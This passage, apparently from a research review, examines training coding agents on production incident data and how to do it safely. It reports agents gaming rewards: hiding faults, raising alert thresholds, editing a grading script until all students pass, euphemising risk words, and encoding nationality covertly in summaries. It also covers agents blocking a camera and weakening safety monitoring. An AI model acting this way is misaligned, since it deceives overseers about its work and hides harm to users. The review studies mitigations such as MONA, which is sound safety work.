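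Training probably wouldn't favour all seven tactics equally. It reinforces common habits sooner, and coding agents handle errors routinely, so swallowing exceptions would probably spread before tactics that depend on knowing how the company rates its incidents. Good error handling would spread for the same reason, and you can't tell the two apart from the incident count alone.

Employers face a similar problem with workplace injuries. If a crew loses its bonus whenever somebody records an injury, a worker with a sprained wrist has a reason not to report it. The recorded injury rate can then fall while the work stays just as dangerous.

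The comparison is imperfect. The injured worker shares in the bonus, whereas a shopper who pays twice gains nothing by staying silent and will often complain, so the checkout's faults are easier to discover. On the other hand, a worker who hides an injury can usually hide only that one, and the pain limits how much a person will hide. A coding agent isn't hurt by the faults it hides and may be able to change the software that records everyone's faults.

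### Training on faults, costs and recovery

Researchers have so far given agents little chance to learn from real incidents. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen gave advice or analysed data supplied to them, six could investigate but not change anything, and only two could make changes. None had been evaluated on whether it learned from the outcomes of incidents.

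Zhao and colleagues found only one controlled production result in the wider literature they reviewed. It came from a 15-month evaluation of Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and takes a limited set of preventive actions. They think this evidence is strong because Narya's range of actions is so narrow. A coding agent that can rewrite the checkout has a much wider range, so its results would be harder to interpret.

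Reinforcement learning has improved an incident-response agent in simulation. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to direct investigations of faults that a benchmark had injected into running applications. At each step the model proposed four next moves, and a language model graded them. Giving sound instructions for the next check counted for 30% of the grade, and choosing the right component to examine counted for another 30%. The other 40% covered the format, the summary of earlier findings, the type of action and how well the model judged its own confidence.

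The model trained on 23 tasks and then attempted 63 others, many of them with types of fault it had not seen.

| Task | Number of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locating it | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Explaining the cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repairing it | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All tasks | 63 | 33.7% | 42.9% |

The agent became much better at detecting problems, but its repairs didn't improve. This may be because a separate, untrained part of the system wrote and ran the repair commands. The agent's score for locating faults fell by one task out of 22, which may be noise. The reward also came from a grader's opinion of each step, not from whether the service recovered or how many incidents followed. The agent therefore had no incident count to manipulate, but it could have learned to write investigation plans that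 merely looked sensible to the grader.

Two other projects used recovery as a target. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge how far a network had recovered by imitating the correct answers in 50,000 worked examples, with no reward for the result. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a model that learned to suggest responses from incident logs. The system then favours the actions with the shortest expected recovery time. A planner like this could go wrong if it counted a service as recovered too early, for example as soon as users could log in again.

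For more than a decade, researchers have tried rewards based on cost and speed with controllers much simpler than coding agents. These controllers decide how many copies of a service to run, or which machine should do which job. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that companies still don't use reinforcement learning for this at scale.

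Khilji and colleagues re-examined three influential systems and found that some of the reported advantages depended on weak competitors. One system learned to adjust the number of copies of a service. When its measurements arrived ten seconds late, it beat the simple controller bundled with its simulator by 965 units of cost. The advantage shrank to 23 units against a controller equivalent to the standard one in Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running online services. When the measurements arrived on time, the standard controller had the lower cost.

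A company that trained a coding agent on incident rates could make the same mistake. The agent might look excellent compared with careless releases, but add little at a company that already tests each change on a few machines and automatically reverses bad ones. These controllers also provide little evidence about whether an agent would hide faults, because they can only add, remove or place computing resources. They can't rewrite an error handler or persuade an engineer to lower a severity rating.

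Khilji and colleagues also object to treating reliability as one term in a reward. They argue that a system must meet its reliability target, so a reward shouldn't let the controller trade reliability against cost. At the checkout, an agent rewarded for both speed and few incidents might accept a few more double charges if that let it finish enough extra work. A fixed limit would rule out that trade, but the agent could still meet the limit by not recording the double charges.

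None of these training experiments used incident rates from a real service. Commercial models are harder to judge. *SREGym* reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, used the benchmark for the release of Scout 1.0, its specialised model for this kind of work, but that does not show what Scout's training rewarded.

### When the alert clears but the fault remains

Some incident-response benchmarks have accepted fixes that only silence the alert. *SREGym* reports that an agent could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, by repeatedly restarting parts of the application, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. In ITBench and another benchmark, an agent could also find and switch off the programs that caused the faults. *SREGym* hides its own fault-causing programs and checks the running system instead of its alerts.

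A reward based on real recovery can still reinforce lucky repairs. In *SREGym*, agents with a wrong diagnosis fixed the problem in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of unrelated noise. Sometimes they matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy or kept trying fixes until one worked.

One type of failure in *SREGym* closely resembles the checkout's Saturday overload. A service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends. The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both interacting causes. They ran on models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. An agent that can't find the cause of an overload has more to gain from the other ways of lowering the incident count.

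*SRE-Marathon* has a catalogue of 700 faults, including bugs that arrive as code changes. Tian and colleagues chose only code-change bugs that pass the service's own unit tests, so the catalogue doesn't show how often tests miss bugs. But they cite a study of a large cloud service that attributes 39.5% of serious incidents to bugs in code or configuration, so such bugs are an important part of the problem.

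Tian and colleagues measure the harm to users with

$$D = \int \min\{1,\; e(t) + \ell(t)\}\; q(t)\, dt$$

where $e(t)$ is the share of requests that fail at time $t$, $\ell(t)$ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second. If 2% of requests fail and another 3% are slow for ten minutes, at 100 requests per second, the total is 3,000 degraded requests. They then divide this by the total from a run with the same faults and no agent. They suggest that their metrics could also serve as training rewards.

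An agent can't lower $D$ by changing an incident's severity or raising an alert threshold. But a swallowed exception wouldn't raise $D$, because a false confirmation page loads quickly and counts as a success. In a real shop, $D$ would also fall if frustrated customers left, because $q(t)$ would shrink. The shop would still need to check orders against payments and count the customers it had lost.

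As another protection, the benchmark's main score divides the agent's successes by the number of faults the benchmark injected, so a fault still counts if the agent never reports it. A shop can't easily copy this because it has no complete list of its own faults. It could introduce a few harmless ones on purpose and check whether the agent reports them, but it would learn less about other kinds of faults.

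Agents in *SRE-Marathon* file their own incident reports. As faults accumulated, a simple agent called ReAct went from making about 4 report calls per two-minute session to more than 35. Many of those reports may have been repetitive, but a reward that subtracted a point for each recorded incident would teach the agent to file none.

Harm to users can also rise or fall without any change in the number of successful repairs. No method in the benchmark repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended. A diagnostic agent called OpsMem repaired none with either of two models, yet compared with having no agent, users suffered 24% more degradation with one model and 23% less with the other. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the difference may be chance. The test was also severe. Faults lasted 4 to 12 minutes, about six were active at once, and the agents had a budget of less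 than $8 a run.

### Models that know the target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest behavioural test of what agents do when honest work misses a target. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, puts agents in 40 simulated workplaces with files, scripts and a performance target. It covers fields such as healthcare, finance and logistics, but not software operations. Some scripts have deliberate loopholes, such as checking that a safety log exists but not whether its contents are real.

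Each scenario comes with two prompts. The *mandated* prompt requires the agent to reach the target. The *incentivised* prompt only gives the reason the target matters, for instance that a hospital needs a certain safety score to avoid an outside audit. Four language models judged whether the agents' actions were violations, defined as intentional breaches of ethical, legal or safety limits. When a judge was also being tested, Li and colleagues excluded its verdict on its own work.

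The current version covers 12 models, with overall violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%. The table shows five of these models. The last column comes from a separate step in which each model judged the record of its own run.

| Model | All runs | Incentivised | Mandated | Violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 82.4% |
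| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% | 93.9% |

Agents broke the limits only slightly more often when they were ordered to reach the target than when they were given an incentive to reach it. In the 473 pairs where both runs worked, they broke the limits in about 34% of mandated runs and 29% of incentivised ones. A company that tells its agent "we hope to have fewer incidents this month" may therefore get much the same behaviour as one that demands fewer incidents.

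Some of the violations closely resemble ways of lowering an incident count. In one scenario, gpt-oss-120b had to report that at least 85% of students had passed, but only 71% had. It read the grading script, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried other marks until every student passed. The smaller gpt-oss-20b ran the script once and accepted the result. In another, GLM-5.1 was reviewing contracts for legal risks, and a script rejected reports containing certain words. The model replaced "high risk" with "elevated concern", much as an agent might play down an incident to get a lower severity rating.

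Agents have interfered with monitoring outside benchmarks too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

The 11 models with any violations later judged between 60.9% and 95.7% of them unethical. Li and colleagues see this as a gap between knowing what is wrong and acting on that knowledge. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the judging prompt asked directly about misbehaviour and included a scoring guide, reminders that an agent in the middle of a task doesn't get. Even so, the result suggests that teaching an agent what counts as a violation wouldn't be enough to prevent one.

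ODCV-Bench put the target in the prompt, not in the training reward. Li and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't support causal claims about training or estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. It also relies on artificial scenarios, and no person checked the judges' scores. Violations fell over time in five of the nine model families compared and rose in four, so newer models could do better or worse.

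The benchmark does give evidence on whether the agent would try such behaviour at all, which is one step in the argument about training. Most of the models broke the limits in at least 25% of runs. At a rate of 25%, a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of including at least one violation. Ordinary maintenance would probably give the agent fewer reasons to cheat than these scenarios do. A model that behaved like Claude Opus 4.7, which had no violations in 40 scenarios, might seldom try it, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% of scenarios.

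A better measure of incidents might not remove the problem, because agents may also break rules when they have no permitted way to reach a goal. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish this from reward hacking, which they trace to a badly specified goal. When they made travel-planning tasks last more than 50 steps, or made the agents' tools unreliable, the agents met fewer of their constraints. Some of those failures could be ordinary mistakes, since long tasks with broken tools are harder. A shop could count every double charge at its checkout correctly and still push its agent towards hiding some, by demanding a month without incidents while the payment provider, which the agent can't repair, keeps failing.

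## Can production data be used without rewarding influence over users and systems?

A shop can learn from its live checkout data without rewarding its coding agent for every way of improving the metrics. Some designs prevent the agent from influencing its reward in a particular way, while others only reduce the reward it can gain that way. All of them have drawbacks, such as taking up reviewers' time or losing useful feedback. Researchers have tested several of these designs in training, but not by training a coding agent on live telemetry.

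### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

A company could reward each step for how useful it looks at the time, rather than for what happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a method of this kind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The trained policy takes the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

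where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the action. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, a person or model who estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Ordinary training would add the rewards from all the later steps, but MONA leaves them out. In practice, the developer splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs a standard update.

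Suppose the checkout agent first tidies the service's logs and then works on the double charges. The reward for the second step depends on recorded incidents. One way of tidying the logs moves payment errors into a file that nobody monitors. The reviewer finds that layout slightly less convenient but doesn't notice that it hides faults.

| First step | Approval | Reward from the second step | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
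|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps errors visible | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides errors | 0.4 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training strengthens the log layout that hides errors, while MONA strengthens the other one, even though the reviewer never noticed that errors were being hidden. If she had happened to prefer the layout that hides errors, MONA would have rewarded it too, but only because of her taste in log files. The agent would still have had no reason to look for layouts that hide errors.

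Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with the causal diagrams used earlier for control incentives. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. This follows because no arrow in MONA's diagram leads from a later state to anything the current action is rewarded for.

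A coding agent could therefore still be rewarded for convincing the reviewer that a change is useful, but not for winning her trust on Monday to get an easier review on Thursday.

### Trivial tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

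After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

Both agents received the same rewards at each step. Under ordinary training, though, the reward for the program also reinforced choosing tests that made it easy to write. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to improve much, and they believe this instruction affected what it tried.

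A coding agent that writes monitoring checks for the checkout and is later scored by them would be in much the same position. Every check could be correct and the set could still miss double charges.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The data was built so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

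The ordinary agent beat that limit by slanting its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality barely affected its results.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly through tone. They suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly. Similarly, an agent's summary to an on-call engineer could be slanted in a way that a search for false statements would miss, even if nobody had trained the agent to avoid detection.

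The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data released with the original experiment and found that the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

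That MONA agent had an ideal overseer, because its approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with a simple model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes a task has little chance to cheat at it. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build a useful overseer than of whether a learned one is safe.

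### When the reviewer checks the dashboard

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the summary's approval. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, this time so that the fixed model would decide by nationality. It still trained on one step at a time, but the approval, though seemingly more objective than an opinion, now depended on the later result.

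The same would happen if a reviewer waited until Friday, counted the week's incidents, and then approved or rejected Monday's change. In the log example, she would see fewer incidents because the change had hidden the errors, so she would approve it. She might believe she was judging the change carefully, but the extra evidence would make her approval easier to exploit.

She can safely use telemetry from before the change. She may learn from last month's double charges that the retry rule is dangerous, and nothing the agent does on Monday can alter them. She can also use Saturday's overload to improve her forecasts for later retry rules without including it in the reward for the action that caused it. This is probably the most useful way to combine MONA with production data, though nobody has tested it.

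A company might instead train a model to forecast incidents from its records of past changes. If recorded incidents usually fell after someone raised an alert threshold, the model would forecast fewer incidents after the next rise, and the agent would earn approval for it. The agent would then be rewarded for hiding faults, even though nobody had waited for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with prediction markets. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they had bet that way. Training the checkout's forecaster on confirmed double charges instead of recorded incidents would avoid the mistake with alert thresholds.

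In the safest kind of approval in the paper, the overseer judges an action by whether she could finish the job herself from that point. In a less restrictive kind, she judges whether the action looks useful, assuming that the agent will carry on. The main experiments used the second kind, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases because people can evaluate a plan more easily than they can produce one.

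### What MONA costs

An agent trained this way won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training could reward that move because AlphaGo won the game.

Useful engineering can also look wrong. Adding a random delay before each retry appears to make the checkout slower, but it stops thousands of retries from reaching the payment service at once. If the reviewer doesn't know this and gives the change a low score, the agent's reward will stay too low until she learns the reason for the delay, even if several Saturdays pass without incident.

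The loss in performance depends on how good the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's policy would be optimal if the overseer had perfect foresight, and at least as good as an expert's if approval were based on the expert's expected results. Neither guarantee applies when the overseer's forecasts are wrong.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding experiment, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In the checkout example, an agent could raise the alert threshold as part of one large change. If the reviewer judges the whole change at once, MONA doesn't help her find the new threshold.

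The remedy is to judge smaller steps, which takes more reviewing. Late in training, attempts in *LEGO-RL* reached about 83 turns, and each task had eight attempts, so approving every turn would take about 664 judgements per task. A company would have to give nearly all of that work to another model, and the agent could learn to take bad steps that the model fails to catch.

A model can also bring bad habits from earlier training. In the grid experiment, MONA removed the camera-blocking habit even from an agent that began by cheating every time, but Farquhar and colleagues did not guarantee that it would do so elsewhere. They advised against using MONA on 2025 systems and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them.

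### Rewarding only some effects

A company may want to reward real results without rewarding every way of producing them. In the 2022 paper that introduced delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues propose *path-specific objectives* for this. The developer marks some variables as delicate and scores each action as if it had left them alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $a$ is the agent's action, and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the value the delicate variables would have had after a default action $\bar{a}$.

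In the paper's toy example, a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, because the short route earns 10 points and the long one earns 1. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the short route, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still use the short route.

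In the earlier checkout example, the shop could mark the alert threshold as delicate and use "change nothing" as the default. Raising the threshold would then score −5, the same as doing nothing, so repairing the code, which would score −1, would become the better choice.

The shop can compute this score if it keeps the raw errors, because it can run the old alert rules on them. Accounting for the agent's influence on the on-call engineer is much harder. If the shop marked her decisions about incidents as delicate, it would have to hold the number of incidents fixed, and the agent would get no reward for repairing the code. The shop would have to separate her standards, which the agent shouldn't influence, from her decisions, which should respond to real faults. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that researchers often can't tell which variables and arrows belong in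 the diagram for a real training setup.

Even with the right diagram, the shop would need to know how the engineer would have judged the repaired service without reading the agent's summary. An A/B test can't show this directly. One group gets the repair and the summary and the other gets neither, but the score must combine the service from the first group with the engineer's opinion from the second. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single time step, although a simulation can compute them under further assumptions.

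The paper suggests cruder estimates, such as assuming that the delicate variable stays at its starting value or changes as it usually does. At the shop, a second engineer who sees the faults but not the agent's summary might provide another estimate. She would still know the agent's reputation, so her judgement wouldn't be fully independent of its past behaviour.

The main experiment used the news recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. The researchers marked users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to earn loyalty through good recommendations. They applied the path-specific score when the outer loop chose which networks to copy. Users' interests drifted less, accuracy barely changed, and training time rose by less than 15%.

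Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. The payment service isn't stable, because a careless retry rule can flood it, so the shop should penalise failures there instead of training the agent to ignore them.

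*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the related objection that an objective can systematically change what people want even when the agent has no control incentive in the formal sense. The paper therefore defines an incentive to influence in a way that covers those cases.

### Learning from the code developers keep

Training on developers' corrections may be a simpler way to learn from use. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Tencent's code completion model to produce the code developers ended up with. When the system makes a suggestion, it saves the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the developer leaves that part of the file or changes the surrounding text, then records the code that is now between the two.

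A second model shortens this code to a piece that a developer could check in seconds, and a verifier removes faulty examples. The completion model then learns by imitating examples, some of which teach it to suggest nothing.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the habits of Tencent's staff. The five-month figures cover a series of improvements to the system and don't come from a randomised comparison.

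Acceptance rose much faster than the share of code the model wrote, which went from 35.2% to 38.3%. If developers produced about as much code as before, the model must have made about 22% fewer suggestions, had shorter ones accepted, or a combination of the two. Part of the gain in acceptance may therefore have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

*Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes *learning*, in which a company fits a model to data it treats as fixed, from *steering*, in which it chooses a model partly for the data people will produce in response to it. One round of Echo's training is learning because the data is already fixed, as it is in Qwen's study of developers' replies.

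But developers edit from the model's draft, and the finished code depends partly on what it suggested. Suppose they add code that swallows an exception in 2% of cases when the draft doesn't contain it, but leave it in 90% of the time when the draft does. If a share $p$ of drafts contain this code, the share in the finished work is

$$0.9p + 0.02(1-p)$$

A model that imitates the finished work will reproduce the new share in its next drafts. If the company keeps retraining this way, the share settles at 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, which is more than eight times the 2% that developers would add to clean drafts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the term "performatively stable" for a model that retraining no longer changes, but a stable model can still be a bad one.

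Echo removes the direct incentive to influence developers within one round because nothing in the process rewards persuasion. Repeated training still preserves whatever developers fail to correct, including code that is hard to understand, so a weaker pressure remains across rounds. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk that existing users may adapt to a model's predictions and make it look more accurate than it would be for other people.

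Echo also has an outer loop, in which its developers used A/B tests and offline benchmarks to choose the mixture of training examples. Dong and colleagues call acceptance an "un-gamifiable" measure, but GitHub found that tuning for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions. Dong and colleagues do acknowledge that finished code may be a developer's temporary compromise rather than the best answer.

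*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) models the final text as depending on both the request and the draft, and compares three ways to train on it. One trains the model to imitate the final text, as Echo does. Another teaches the model to prefer the final text to its draft. If the user changed nothing, the two texts are identical and the example has no effect, so this method doesn't directly reinforce uncorrected mistakes.

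The third penalises the model for how much a developer edits its draft. In live training, this would reward an agent whenever the developer left its draft alone, even if she did so because she was tired or a confident comment had discouraged her from checking. Of the three, it gives the agent the clearest incentive to influence her.

Combining the methods worked best in the researchers' tests with simulated users. Their final system trains several models and increasingly uses the one whose output has received the fewest edits. This selection is another outer loop, and it could favour a model that discourages editing even if none of the models trained on live users.

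Another problem with learning from corrections is that people often know things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 clinical notes that a commercial AI tool drafted and clinicians edited. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians added at least one detail that the model's inputs didn't support, such as something they had learned in an unrecorded conversation.

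Real edits aren't public, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset of hospital summaries to test the effect of training. Models trained on all the edits produced summaries closer to the clinicians' own, but with more unsupported claims. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the added unsupported claims. A coding model could develop the same problem. If a developer changes a timeout to 12 seconds after a phone call with the payment provider, the training data contains only the number, and the model may learn to make up others.

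This filter did better than the one that pushed the booking assistant towards subtler deception, perhaps because the edits were fixed before training began.

### Simpler measures

A company can keep production data out of the reward and use it only to evaluate finished models. This removes the direct path from users and telemetry to the weights, but choosing the model with the best live results still selects for those results. Rejecting models that fail a test applies less selection pressure than ranking them. If the shop releases each new model unless double charges rise, each decision uses at most one bit of information from the test, compared with up to three bits for picking the best of eight models.

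Keeping one measure out of training also gives the shop an independent check. For example, the shop could train on incident counts and use the payment provider's records only for evaluation. If incidents fall while double charges stay the same, the agent has probably learned to hide faults. The shop can then turn those faults into sandbox tasks, as Cursor does with users' complaints.

**Protected metrics.** *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to find the points that need extra protection, including the mechanism that computes the reward. The shop could calculate the reward with a fixed set of alert rules that the agent can't edit, and use a separate set to wake engineers. The agent could then silence a noisy alert in the second set without improving its score.

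Write protection isn't enough if the agent controls what reaches the protected system. For example, the agent's code can catch an exception and never report it. A payment provider's records are safer because another company creates them. Qwen's added checks on test rewards greatly reduced cheating in a sandbox, but no such check can stop an agent from influencing an engineer's judgement.

Heath describes a related problem in intrusion detection systems, where an agent could raise alert thresholds a little at a time, with a good reason for each change, until the system missed real attacks. A reviewer who approves each small change might not notice their combined effect, so the organization would also need to limit how far a threshold can move in total.

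**Opposing metrics.** The shop could also reward finished work alongside low incident counts, to discourage the agent from refusing risky requests. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a combined reward for a model that gathers evidence with tools before judging other models' work. The model earned credit for using tools only if its final judgement was correct. It searched too much when tool use earned credit regardless of the judgement, and too little when only the judgement earned credit.

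A similar condition could help at the checkout, where a request would earn credit only if it caused no double charges. Suppose the reward is instead 1 point per finished request minus 0.1 per double charge. An agent that finishes 12 requests and causes 20 double charges scores 10, while one that finishes 9 and causes none scores 9. If four of the first agent's requests caused all 20 double charges, replacing the penalty with the condition lowers its score to 8, below the safer agent's 9.

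Neither version removes a way for the agent to influence users or systems. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cautions that each component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. For example, rewarding the agent for each finished request could teach it to split one request into five.

**Short attribution windows.** In MONA's grid experiment, agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. With a short horizon and no approval, they often failed to complete the task. When the camera was harder to block, agents could safely optimise over more steps. A developer would therefore need a window shorter than the quickest harmful strategy, without knowing that strategy in advance. At the checkout, raising an alert threshold can increase the agent's reward within an hour, so a window short enough to exclude that effect would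 also exclude most of what the shop wants to learn. An outer loop can still reward later effects. Context swapping only weakens that pressure, because learners eventually return to environments they have already changed.

### What researchers have tested

| Measure | What it removes or weakens | Main cost | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Removes credit for later rewards; leaves influence over the overseer | Reviewing each step; losing good strategies that nobody foresees | Yes, in two language-model tasks and a grid |
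| Path-specific objectives | Removes control incentives over the variables marked as delicate | Estimating what would have happened otherwise | Yes, in a toy problem and a simulated recommender |
| Imitating corrected code | Removes direct reward for approval within a round | Copying users' shortcuts and unsupported details | Yes, with live code completion, but without measuring influence |
| Evaluation only | Removes direct rewards; leaves selection between models | Slower, less detailed feedback | Companies do it, but these studies don't test whether it reduces influence |
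| Protected metrics | Removes some ways to tamper with the measurement | Less freedom to change monitoring | Yes, with sandbox tests; only proposed for live telemetry |
| Opposing metrics | Makes particular tactics less profitable | More components to exploit | Yes, for a model that judges other models' work; only proposed for incident rates |
| Short windows | Removes direct credit for later effects | Losing credit for slow benefits | Yes, in simulations |

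A shop could combine several of these by taking its measure of double charges from the payment provider, having reviewers judge each change before release, and using engineers' reactions only for evaluation. The agent would then have little to gain from editing alerts or building trust over several weeks. It could still gain from a misleading explanation that wins approval for the current step, so reviewers would need to inspect the change itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it.
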